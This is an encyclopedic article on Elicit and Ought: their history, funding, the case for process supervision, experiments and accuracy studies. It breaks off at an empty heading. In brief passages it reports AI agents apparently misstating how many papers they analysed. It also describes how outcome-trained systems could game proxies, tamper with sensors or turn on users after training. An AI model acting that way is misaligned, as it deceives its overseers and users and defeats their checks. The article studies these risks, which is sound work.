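# Elicit, the AI research assistant that came out of the nonprofit Ought

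## What Elicit is and how it separated from Ought

Elicit is an American company that sells AI tools for finding, screening and summarising scientific evidence. A user types a research question, and the software searches a database of papers, picks out the relevant ones, copies facts from them into a table and writes a report with citations. The company grew out of Ought, a nonprofit research lab that worked on AI alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, even when people cannot easily check the result. Elicit became a separate, for-profit business in September 2023. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist by training, is its chief executive, and Jungwon Byun, who came from financial technology, is its chief operating officer.

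By October 2026, Elicit offered search across 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, and a "research agent" that also draws on public data sources and documents the customer uploads. Its newest feature at that point let customers schedule the agent to run daily or weekly. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to search every Monday for new evidence on CAR-T therapies, which treat cancer with re-engineered immune cells, then update a summary and note what changed. According to the Foresight Institute's profile page, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, the company now focuses on the life sciences.

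Elicit first set out to automate the systematic review, a literature review that follows a fixed, published procedure for searching, selecting and analysing studies. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a podcast interview with both founders, Byun said that a review typically takes about five people more than a year. They start with perhaps 10,000 papers and screen them against the review's inclusion criteria, which leaves a few hundred or as few as 50. They then extract data by copying the same facts, such as sample size or outcome, from each study into a table, usually with two people on every paper and a third to review their work. Byun argued that such a structured procedure lends itself to automation. The procedure also fitted an idea that Ought had been working on for years.

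### The idea behind the product

Ought used the term "factored cognition" for answering a hard question by splitting it into small sub-questions, answering each separately, and combining the answers. Ought's *Progress Update July 2018* (2018) asked whether "individual agents who don't know the big picture" could handle the sub-questions. Those agents were people in the early experiments, and language models later replaced them.

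James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, gave a worked example in August 2022, during a question-and-answer session that Ought held on the Effective Altruism Forum. He took the question "Was this a double-blind study?" A study is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment and who is getting a placebo, or dummy treatment. Brady split the question into one about the participants and one about the researchers, instead of giving a language model the whole paper and asking for a yes or no. For the participants, the system asks whether the study used a placebo and whether they knew if they were getting it. To find out whether there was a placebo, it looks for paragraphs about placebos and asks whether each one says the study used one. The model then has only one narrow question to answer about one paragraph. It typically gives a confidence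 level and the phrases that support its answer, which a person can check by reading the paragraph.

Brady was replying to someone who wanted a picture of the design, whether or not it already worked, so the example is not evidence of what the product did in 2022. The example is also flawed, because a trial that compares two active drugs can be double-blind without a placebo, and a system that followed Brady's steps could get such a trial wrong. But a researcher could find the faulty step in the list and fix it.

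Process supervision means building or training an AI system by checking its reasoning steps, which can reveal flaws that good results hide. Outcome-based training rewards good final results, whatever steps produced them. Suppose a developer trained a model to identify double-blind studies, using thousands of papers labelled with the right answer. The model might learn that papers in certain journals are usually double-blind. It would score well, and nobody would know why until it met a paper that broke the pattern. Ought's *Updates* places AI systems on a spectrum between the two approaches and puts Ought's own work at the process end. In the 2022 session, Ought said it expected to reduce training on final results, but not to avoid it altogether.

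### From research lab to product

Sources differ on when Ought started. The company profile *Elicit*, updated in April 2026, gives 2017. Civic Intelligence's *Ought Inc* reproduces a tax return in which Ought reported that it was formed in Delaware in 2016. The later date may be when the lab started work. The earliest filing in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* covers the year to February 2018 and shows revenue of $118,275 and no pay for Stuhlmüller.

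Stuhlmüller told Latent Space why the lab was a nonprofit. Academia made it hard to hire good engineers and tied everything to the next paper, and a startup seemed too early because the technology to put reasoning into machines was not ready. The later move into business returned to an option he had considered at the start.

An early team page from before Byun joined lists two outside board members at Ought: Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, and Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. Byun arrived in 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *Jungwon Byun*, and first appears in the tax filings for the year to February 2020, as "Cofounder & COO". The title is a little odd, since she joined three years after Ought was formed. Stuhlmüller explained on the podcast that Ought and Elicit had become so different from what he started that it was fair to say she co-founded them.

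Ought began work on Elicit in 2020, after finishing a round of experiments at the end of 2019 (Ought, 2020). Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), from that autumn, presented Elicit as software for people who estimate the probability of future events, and called forecasting "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking". Elicit had nothing to do with literature reviews at first. By December, jungofthewon was looking for testers on the forum LessWrong for a research assistant based on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year (*Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, 2020). Byun dates the decision to build a product to the start of 2021, which probably explains why some accounts begin then.

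The founders had considered literature review before forecasting but dropped it because they assumed many others would build tools for it. They returned to it because forecasters struggled more with the research behind their probabilities than with the probabilities themselves, and because people signing up for the early research assistant overwhelmingly gave literature review as their reason on the sign-up form. Byun recalled on the podcast that even after seeing those answers, the team resisted the idea for a while because it sounded so hard.

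### The terms of the separation

In September 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and transferred most of its staff there. According to the announcement by Ought's board, the decision to sell lay with Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three independent directors who had no conflicts of interest in the new company. They had advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation of the intellectual property. Ought received an equity stake in Elicit. The announcement doesn't include the size of the stake or the valuation.

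The directors thought the sale was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, because Elicit could raise money and grow as a company. They also thought Ought's stake in the company made the sale prudent on financial grounds alone. They expected Ought's operations to be minimal for the next few years. If Elicit does well and returns profits to its investors, Ought "may resume activities", so any future alignment research at Ought depends on Elicit's commercial success.

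Ought's return for the year to February 2023, as Civic Intelligence reproduces it, lists Stuhlmüller as the organisation's "sole member", with the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on a sale of substantially all its assets. Stuhlmüller, who went on to run the buyer, therefore had the power to choose the seller's board seven months before the sale, though Ought may have changed that arrangement before September. There were also real safeguards for the board's independence. Evans and Christiano had been directors since at least early 2018, well before Elicit existed, and Ought's conflict-of-interest policy required the board to judge a conflict without the conflicted person present. According to ProPublica's data, Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023, and Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive of Ought that August. None of this suggests the price was unfair, but an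 outsider cannot judge its fairness without knowing the valuation or the size of the stake.

Ought became much less active after the separation. Its expenses fell from $2.4 million in the year to February 2024 to $43,510 the year after. Its net assets dropped by about $3.75 million in the year of the separation, though it reported a loss of only $250,000. Revenue of $8.2 million then raised total assets to $10.1 million by February 2025. The summary figures from ProPublica and Civic Intelligence do not explain the drop in net assets or the later rise in total assets.

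### Grants, investors and legal form

Charitable money paid for nearly everything up to the separation. The foundation Open Philanthropy made three grants for general support, starting with $525,000 in May 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* explains that the foundation considered the research important and neglected, and adds that "Paul Christiano is excited by Ought's plan and work, and we trust his judgement." Christiano was not an independent judge, since he was a technical adviser to the foundation, was making a separate grant to Ought and sat on Ought's board. A grant of $1 million over two years followed in November 2019, and Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a third, of $1,593,333, in January 2020.

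Other funders came later. According to a page on the EA Forum, Ought had received $5 million by July 2022 from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as well as nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023), published in July 2023, two months before the separation, lists a further $358,000. Its summary mentions both Elicit and Ought's advocacy of process supervision. The filings listed by ProPublica show contributions totaling about $14.5 million over the six years to February 2024.

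Investors have since put in about twice as much. Elicit announced a $9 million seed round together with its new legal form. Fifty Years, an early-stage technology fund, led the round. Individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, in a round led by the venture capital firms Spark Capital and Footwork. There is no sign of a later round. The job site Simplify, whose page on Elicit covers product news up to September 2026, still lists two rounds totaling $31 million.

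Elicit is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, also requires directors to consider people materially affected by the company's conduct, and requires the company to report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Directors need not put the public purpose ahead of profit. The company need not publish its report or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance these interests. Anyone can order a copy of a Delaware company's charter from the state. Elicit's announcement gives its mission, "to scale up good reasoning using machine learning, starting with researchers", but not the charter's wording.

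Ought had seen a risk in becoming a business. In the 2022 session, a member of the team described an ongoing tension between product and research, since the most useful thing for users might teach nothing about alignment, and the best fix for a product problem might be a bigger model. The same person added that handling this tension well would probably be harder "if we were a for-profit". On the Latent Space podcast, after Elicit became a company, Byun was more optimistic. He said the company would be "opinionated about how we make money", and that mission and revenue pointed the same way because a tool that does not help people find the truth will not sell. That argument is plausible when customers can tell a rigorous answer from one that only looks rigorous, but it is weaker when they cannot, and alignment researchers worry most about those cases.

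### User numbers

Elicit reported over 200,000 researchers a month in September 2023 and more than 400,000 a month in early 2025. In October 2026 its homepage read "trusted by over 5 million researchers", with no time period. That figure probably counts everyone who has ever signed up or tried the product, since a monthly figure would mean use had grown more than twelvefold in about 20 months. If so, it can't be compared with the earlier numbers. The profile *Elicit* gave "2M+ researchers" in April 2026, also without a period, so even the recent growth is hard to judge.

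Here too, "researchers" is a loose term for Elicit's users. Byun said on the podcast that a very large share of them come for personal reasons, or for a mix of personal and professional ones. He mentioned people interested in their own health and parents of children with rare diseases.

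## The case for supervising reasoning steps, and the team's experiments

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post for Ought. They said it contained almost no new ideas, and credited any new ones mostly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher.

### The 2022 argument

People can trust a piece of work because similar work has turned out well before, or because they understand how its parts fit together. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists who date the earliest stone tools have no written record to check against, so they reason from the age of the surrounding sediment.

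Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that for long-term questions, understanding the parts is often the only reason to trust an answer. A developer who wanted to train a model to predict the thirty-year effects of a policy would have to wait thirty years to score its answers. Results are much easier to collect for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. If developers trained only on results, AI would therefore get good at persuasion well before it got good at policy, forecasting or alignment research. Ought wanted to correct that imbalance by supervising reasoning steps, which depends on factored cognition. If nobody can split a thirty-year question into short questions that a person can judge, supervising the steps is no easier than supervising the result.

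Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected outcome-based training to become dangerous as systems improved. Nobody can specify a goal like avoiding every side effect people would dislike, so developers train on measurable proxies, which do not fully distinguish good outcomes from those that only seem good. A capable system might find it easier to raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. In a process-based system, designers build each component for a role they understand and do not tune the whole system to a final score, so training rewards such tricks less.

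This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A supervisor's rating of a single step is a measurement too, and a capable system could learn to write steps that only look sound. The argument holds only if the steps are small enough for a supervisor to judge reliably, and Ought had already had trouble achieving this in an experiment with people.

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote the post with urgency because they expected the choice of method to be hard to reverse. Once a developer has a system made of separate parts, training them all together will almost always improve any one score, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. They thought process-based systems might also sustain themselves if one part reviewed proposed changes and rejected those that blurred a component's role, though they admitted that this pull was weaker. A commenter asked why developers under pressure to improve results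 would add that rule, and suggested that process-based systems were likelier to win through cheap, reusable modules. Stuhlmüller and Byun concluded that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will want an alternative for the most important uses, and somebody needs to have worked out how to build it by then.

### Why build a product

In its theory of change, also from 2022, Ought gave two conditions for success. Elicit had to greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, and it had to be a machine-learning system that could grow while people still supervised its steps. Meeting the second condition would teach the field something about building safe general-purpose AI. About 1,500 people used Elicit each month at the time.

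Brady wrote that alignment researchers already knew many of the dangerous ways to build AI but lacked alternatives that were both safer and able to compete. He wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" of such an alternative for certain complex tasks, which other developers would copy "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". This only works if step-by-step systems perform at least as well as competing systems, so accuracy mattered to the alignment plan as well as to the product.

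A reader of the theory of change worried that Elicit would speed up AI development more than AI safety. Ought replied that if Elicit were useful enough to matter for one, it would be very useful for the other too. Ought also planned to favour safety researchers, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". The reply is incomplete because far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so a tool equally useful to both groups could still widen the gap. The reader also asked whether Ought should put less weight on commercial success. Ought answered that, as a nonprofit, it had "no obligation to make a commercially successful product". This was true until September 2023.

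### Judging an argument in pieces

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested, without using an AI model, whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one piece of it. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The employee then argued for the claim, even when it was false, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second person added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges each rated a single step, such as whether some quotations supported one of the smaller claims. If the combined rating for any step fell below a cut-off, the original claim counted as false.

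The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. People who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. When people judged the full arguments piece by piece, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy was 65% with shorter arguments, which had quotations but no smaller claims. Ought could not show that the deeper arguments did better, which matters because factored cognition has to improve with depth to handle hard questions.

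Even the 69% overstates the result, because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Three other settings it reported gave 67%, 59% and 55%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. The employees who wrote the claims also knew the purpose of the experiment and picked claims that suited short arguments. Ought itself listed all of these flaws, though not the 51% comparison, and described the work as exploratory.

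The mistakes are more informative than the scores. At one intermediate setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had meant as a comment on immature adults. The clues to their real age were scattered through the review, so no short quotation was enough to reveal the mistake. A person who read the whole review would probably have caught it, but the experiment was designed so that no judge could read it all.

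### Finding and repairing the failing step

By January 2023, language models had replaced the human judges. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described a method for improving programs that make many separate calls to a model. A developer runs a simple program on papers with known answers, finds the step that fails, splits or repairs it, and runs the program again.

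One of their tasks was to decide whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. They started with the method Elicit used at the time. A small model called monoT5 picked the paragraph most relevant to the question, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI successor to GPT-3, answered from that paragraph alone. This program correctly identified whether a placebo was used in 71% of 48 trials, and described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 trials.

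The team then looked at the 14 trials the program had got wrong. All 14 had used a placebo, but each time monoT5 had missed the paragraph that showed this most clearly. In ten of them, text-davinci-002 had received no evidence of a placebo. So the team rebuilt the search step. The new program checked every paragraph separately for a placebo and combined the answers. As a second method, it listed the groups in the trial, then checked whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could tell which group they were in.

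Accuracy rose to 98%, but the team inspected the runs and found that the second route had contributed almost nothing. Whenever the model tentatively identified a placebo group, it also decided that participants might be able to tell, and the program returned "unclear". A developer who saw only the final score would have thought both routes worked. For the descriptions, the team had the program rank paragraphs by comparing them in pairs and answer from several of the best, because the details are often scattered through a paper. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, or from 5 trials to 13.

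The team made these inspections with the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which Ought (2022) had released as free software that October, along with a tutorial. ICE records the calls in a program, including the exact text sent to the model and the reply. Some runs had thousands of calls. A developer can open a run as a tree to find the call that went wrong, or compare every call to the same step in a table. Splitting the work into calls also helps because a model that writes out its reasoning in a single reply may have reached its answer in some other way. If a later call receives only the output of an earlier one, and cannot answer without it, the developer knows that the final answer depended on that output, but still cannot see what happens inside each call.

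Reppert and colleagues used text-davinci-002 for two further tasks. On 135 groups of participants, accuracy at reporting how well they had stuck to their treatment rose from 53% to 70%. On 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions about papers on language processing, accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. In both tasks, the program still chose passages and then answered from them. The gains came from choosing passages better and showing the model worked examples, so they are weak evidence for splitting questions into ever smaller parts.

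Some of the improvements look smaller beside simple alternatives. A keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" correctly identified whether a trial used a placebo 94% of the time, compared with 98% for the full program, though it scored only 10% on describing the placebo. For the adherence task, the papers gave information on only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, above the starting program and 11 points below the final one. Reppert and colleagues describe the test trials as held out (kept aside until the end), but the numbers of errors they analysed match those on the test set, so it is unclear how much the team had seen of those trials when it designed the repairs.

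The comparison closest to end-to-end reasoning put as much of the paper as possible into one prompt. It scored 69% on the presence of a placebo and 30% on descriptions. Long papers did not fit, because text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens (word fragments), including its answer. Reppert and colleagues thought their programs helped mostly by getting around this difficulty with long texts, an advantage that shrinks as models learn to read whole papers. They also had the correct answers throughout and used them to find the faulty steps, whereas the 2022 argument was about questions for which nobody has the correct answer.

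### Checking summaries claim by claim

In October 2023, a month after the separation, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) applied the idea to "hallucinations" in *Factored Verification*, defining them as claims that the supplied sources do not support. Their method splits a summary into claims, has a model estimate the probability that the sources support each one, and multiplies the probabilities. If a summary has ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the whole summary has only about a 60% chance of being right. The multiplication treats errors in different claims as independent, an assumption they made for simplicity.

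They first tried the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark in which some summaries contain a planted error. With ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, separate checks were right 71.2% of the time, against 61.2% when the model reasoned step by step in one reply. With GPT-4, the figures were 76.2% and 75.5%. Splitting the work helped the weaker model a lot but the stronger one very little, which raises doubts about a method meant to keep up as models improve.

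George and Stuhlmüller then took 200 searches by Elicit users and had four models summarise eight abstracts for each. A model checked every cited sentence against its sources, wrote a critique of the unsupported ones, and revised the summary. When they inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand, they agreed with it on all the sentences it had passed but on only 66% of those it had flagged. They therefore estimated that the true number of hallucinations was two-thirds of the reported number.

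| Model | Reported per summary, before and after correction | Estimated per summary, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 → 0.69 | 0.84 → 0.46 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.93 → 0.735 | 0.62 → 0.49 |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 → 1.43 | 1.55 → 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 → 1.86 | 1.57 → 1.24 |

Simply asking GPT-4 to find and fix its own false claims raised the number of reported hallucinations from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary, so the separate checks did contribute something. Many of the errors were subtle. One summary said a study had found that certain family doctors got their patients shorter waiting times, when the abstract said only that the study had looked into whether they did.

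The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The team used the same kind of automatic check to guide the corrections and to count the errors afterwards, so a revision that satisfied the checker without fixing the error would count as progress. The estimates apply the same two-thirds figure before and after correction, so if the revisions removed mostly false alarms, the real improvement was smaller.

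None of these experiments tested an AI system that was trying to mislead its overseers. The 2020 test came closest, but it used Ought employees, who wrote short arguments about film reviews for claims they believed to be false. The models in the later work made ordinary mistakes. Reppert and colleagues gave deceptive models, including ones that behave well in training and then turn on their users, as one reason to prefer process supervision. Their results don't show whether a developer using ICE would catch such a model.

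### The objection from performance

The main objection to process supervision is that hand-built systems tend to lose to systems trained end to end, with all their parts tuned together for the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun raised it themselves in 2022, when they called the history of machine learning "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training had replaced the structured systems researchers started with. A year later, Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless someone built the infrastructure to support process supervision at scale.

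The team replied that tools like ICE would make each repair faster, and that models would eventually split up the tasks, find the errors and rewrite the programs themselves. Stuhlmüller and Byun added that the big laboratories preferred to supervise outcomes partly because of habit and existing equipment, and that good results could change this. They also thought a world of mostly process-based systems with a little outcome-based tuning would probably be safe enough. The team's experiments offer little evidence that this plan would keep process-based systems competitive. The plan also changes what supervision means, since machines might do almost all of the checking, though Reppert and colleagues hoped people could always understand "in principle" how a model solved a task.

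Other laboratories compared the two kinds of feedback directly on mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on grade-school problems. The two methods gave similar rates of wrong final answers. For example, when a second model helped choose among the solutions, the rates were 16.6% with outcome-based feedback and 14.8% with process-based feedback. The methods differed more in the reasoning behind correct answers. Among solutions with the right final answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers had at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method in that comparison. These rates are noisy because the human raters often disagreed.

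Another result from Uesato and colleagues complicates Ought's argument. They trained a scoring model only on whether final answers were right, but its scores matched the correctness of individual steps better than that of the final answers. Training on those scores reduced the rate of flawed reasoning to 5.5%. The scoring model had learned from outcomes alone much of what process supervision was supposed to teach, though the researchers warned that this might be specific to their dataset.

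OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) reported a result more favourable to process supervision, using models built on GPT-4 and harder competition problems. People labelled 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or unclear, and a scoring model trained on those labels picked the best of many attempted solutions. It chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a scoring model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, and process supervision did better there too.

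This was encouraging for Brady's hope, since it gave developers a selfish reason to check steps. But Lightman and colleagues trained only the model that chose among solutions, and left open what would happen if they used its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The labels were also expensive. Later researchers avoided this expense by labeling steps automatically, as *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) describes. The usual approach is to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Because these step labels are based on outcomes, they don't help with questions whose answers nobody knows.

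More recent work continues step checking, with models as the checkers. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) introduces a method in which language models test whether each step of a mathematical solution follows from the problem and the earlier valid steps. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 result in support of a checker that verifies arithmetic and the origin of citations while a system is running. The checker has no access to the correct answers, so it is closer to the conditions Ought cared about than *Iterated Decomposition* was. But arithmetic and citations are much easier to check than the assumptions behind a thirty-year forecast. The direct comparisons from 2022 and 2023 used models far weaker than those of 2026, so they cannot show which kind of training works better now.

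## How the product works and how accurate it is

### A research question, stage by stage

Elicit has published a sample review on whether GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, are effective and safe for adults with alcohol use disorder. In the version released in May 2026, a user with that question would begin with the search. A keyword search finds papers that contain chosen terms and returns the same list each time unless the database changes. A semantic search ranks papers by how close their meaning is to the question, so it can find papers that use different wording, but Elicit concedes that it is less transparent and harder to reproduce. The software can run both kinds of search on PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), ClinicalTrials.gov, Elicit's own corpus and the customer's databases, and then removes duplicates. One review can take in up to 40,000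 papers.

The software then suggests inclusion criteria, which the user can change. Here they might require adult participants with the disorder and a group that took one of the drugs. Elicit's *Systematic Literature Reviews* explains that a model scores every paper on each criterion and supports its decisions with quotations and reasons for exclusion. Screening covers abstracts and then full texts. The model can assist two human reviewers or act as the second reviewer alongside one person.

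For the trials that remain, the user names the facts to collect, such as the dose, the number of participants and the change in drinking. A model fills in a table, and each cell links to the passage, table or figure it came from. A model then writes a report on up to 200 papers, with citations in the text and a diagram of how many papers were excluded at each stage. A reader who doubts a claim about drinking can follow the citation to the trial and check the supporting quotation. Brady's double-blind example also paired a narrow answer with the words that support it.

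### The Research Agent

Many research questions, such as how rival products compare across regulatory filings and press releases, don't fit this procedure. Elicit launched the Research Agent for these questions in December 2025 (Elicit, 2025). The agent asks the user clarifying questions, turns the request into a program and runs it. By the end of September 2026, Elicit was also moving its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data into the agent, according to its product log (Elicit, 2026).

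Brady explained the design at an Anthropic developer conference. The summary in Anthropic's *Making agentic workflows trustworthy and verifiable with a custom DSL* (2026) describes one component that writes a plan in Elicit's own programming language, another that interprets the plan, and a set of models that carry out the tasks. A second-hand account of the talk, AI Learning's *Trustworthy Agentic Workflows with a Custom DSL*, calls the language AshPL and describes it as a cut-down version of Python. AshPL has no open-ended loops, so every program must finish, and a person can read the steps before they run. The interpreter is ordinary software that cannot skip a step or depart from the plan, and it logs each action and stores each result. If a user changes the third step of ten, only that step and the ones that depend on it run again.

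In a June 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, "Radically Better Reasoning", Stuhlmüller described the problem this is meant to solve. A few days earlier, his team had asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many papers they had analysed, some said fewer than 100. Stuhlmüller blamed outcome-based training, since a report can look finished whether or not the model read everything. This is the company's own anecdote about its competitors, and he gave no count of the papers each agent read. An agent's answer about its own work is also weaker evidence than a log of the files it opened.

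Byun said on the same podcast that Elicit can apply one process to 10,000 documents and treat number 9,999 the same as number 5, and that no other model can guarantee this. Stuhlmüller was more cautious, and thought Anthropic had recently launched a feature with similar properties. The interpreter guarantees only that a model receives every paper and the same question about it. The model can still misread a paper, and the interpreter will run a badly designed plan as written.

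### Tests of data extraction

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen et al., 2025) tested whether Elicit or ChatGPT could replace one of the two people who usually extract data from each paper. It compared the tools' answers for 30 articles from three finished reviews with data that two people had extracted independently. For each article, the tools had to report the study design, the participants' characteristics, and a review-specific variable tied to the main outcome. The researchers ran both tools on 5 July 2024, using prompts refined over four rounds and Elicit's "high accuracy" mode.

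Elicit scored 92% on both precision and recall, and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, scored 91% on precision and 89% on recall. The difference between the tools was not statistically significant. Both of Elicit's scores come from 83 correct extractions out of 90. Eighty of those were complete, and the other three lacked one data point, which the scoring rules allowed. All seven failures were in the review-specific variable, which matters most for a review's conclusions. Elicit got 23 of 30 right on that variable.

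*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) reported results that look much worse. The researchers ran 20 randomised trials through Elicit in August and September 2024 and compared seven variables with human summaries on FIT-Nursing Care, a German-language platform for nurses. Elicit's extraction was fuller than the human one in 29.3% of cases and equal in 20.7%. In 45.7% it was only "partially equal", meaning something important was missing, and in 4.3% it was different or wrong. Elicit gave more detail than the humans on study design in all 20 trials, but less on the effects of the intervention in 19 of them.

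Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Helms Andersen and colleagues accepted an answer with one missing data point, while Bianchi and colleagues put an answer with an important omission in a lower category. Two-thirds of the Copenhagen test covered study design and participants, which Elicit handles well. The Swiss test also covered interventions and their effects, which take more words to describe and leave more to omit. For the reference answers, the Copenhagen reviewers had extracted specific facts for a review, whereas FIT-Nursing Care's researchers had summarised each study for nurses, so Elicit could lose marks for choosing different details. Bianchi and colleagues also mostly used Elicit's default columns, adjusting only two.

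The studies agree much more closely on how often Elicit extracted incorrect data. This happened in about 4% of extractions in both, four of 90 in Copenhagen and six of 140 in the Swiss test, if "deviating" means wrong. So Elicit in mid-2024 seldom reported something false but often left things out, especially about results.

*Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (December 2025) checked data extracted by Elicit and by human reviewers against an agreed set of correct answers for 602 data points from 43 studies. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the humans 86.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, though that doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

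There is less evidence on newer versions. A 2026 systematic review, *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, used Elicit in September and October 2025 to draft its data extractions. The reviewers disagreed with the draft in 3 of 15 studies, affecting about 0.9% of the fields. This is encouraging, but it comes from a small sample checked within a working review. The reviewers also noted that Elicit selected the language model for each task and that they could not control the choice, which makes the work harder to repeat.

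In May 2026, the company itself reported 96% accuracy on methods, participants and interventions. That figure does not cover results, where Elicit was weakest in both 2024 tests. The company also cites a randomised trial, not yet formally published, in which 1.0% of Elicit's data points were hallucinations, about the same rate as for experienced human reviewers.

### Tests of search and screening

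Elicit did much worse at finding studies. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested it on the questions behind four recent reviews and compared the studies it found with those the original teams had included. Lau and Golder used the Review mode of Elicit Pro, a paid plan, in February and March 2025. The software then picked the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and screened their titles and abstracts.

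One of the four was an umbrella review, or review of existing reviews, on the harms of vaping in people under 25. The original team had screened 381 records and included 56 reviews. Elicit kept 38 of its 500 papers after screening. Of these, 14 were among the original 56, and two more met the criteria but had been missed by the original team, which brought the number of eligible reviews to 58. Elicit found 16 of the 58, a recall of 28%. Of the 42 it missed, 31 were never among the 500 papers, and Elicit screened out the other 11, some because of "uncertainty regarding specific age range". Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searched, listed 26 of the 31, so the search was a bigger problem than the database's coverage.

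| Review | Eligible studies | Never retrieved | Wrongly screened out | Found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 58 | 31 | 11 | 16 | 27.6% | 42.1% |
| Physical activity | 51 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 21 | 8 | 16 | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Elicit's recall averaged 39.5%, far below the 90% that Lau and Golder give as the minimum for a systematic review. The original searches averaged 94.5%, though that figure is slightly high because neither calculation includes eligible studies that both methods missed. But Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original teams had missed, and Lau and Golder recommend it as a supplement to a conventional search. They suggest that it did best on fertility treatment because the criteria for drug trials are clearer than those for public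 health.

Lau and Golder were impressed that Elicit's precision averaged 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches, but they measured Elicit's precision after screening and the original searches' before it. A human team's precision would also be much higher after screening. Before screening, Elicit's 500 papers on vaping included 27 eligible reviews, a precision of about 5%, compared with 15% for the original search.

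During screening, Elicit accepted nine papers on physical activity from before 2015, although the criteria explicitly excluded them. It also retrieved two copies of the same study and gave only one a passing score. Elicit kept 70 (67%) of the 104 studies from the original reviews that reached screening. In its own test that March, Elicit had reported 94% for screening.

The product has changed a lot since then. Elicit has removed the limit of 500 papers, at least on the more expensive plans, and added keyword searches. The company tested the new version against 994 Cochrane reviews, medical reviews known for their strict methods. It reported that a single semantic search found 95% of the included studies, that abstract screening kept 97% of the relevant papers, and that full-text screening kept 99.5%. If misses at each stage are independent, the whole process would keep about 92% of the relevant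 studies, just above the 90% minimum. That would be much higher than 39.5%, but the figures come from the company and from a different set of reviews. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues' *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* also compares Elicit with Cochrane reviews. Researchers from Pfizer worked on it, but four of its eight authors work at Elicit, so it is not an independent check either.

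### The company's benchmarks

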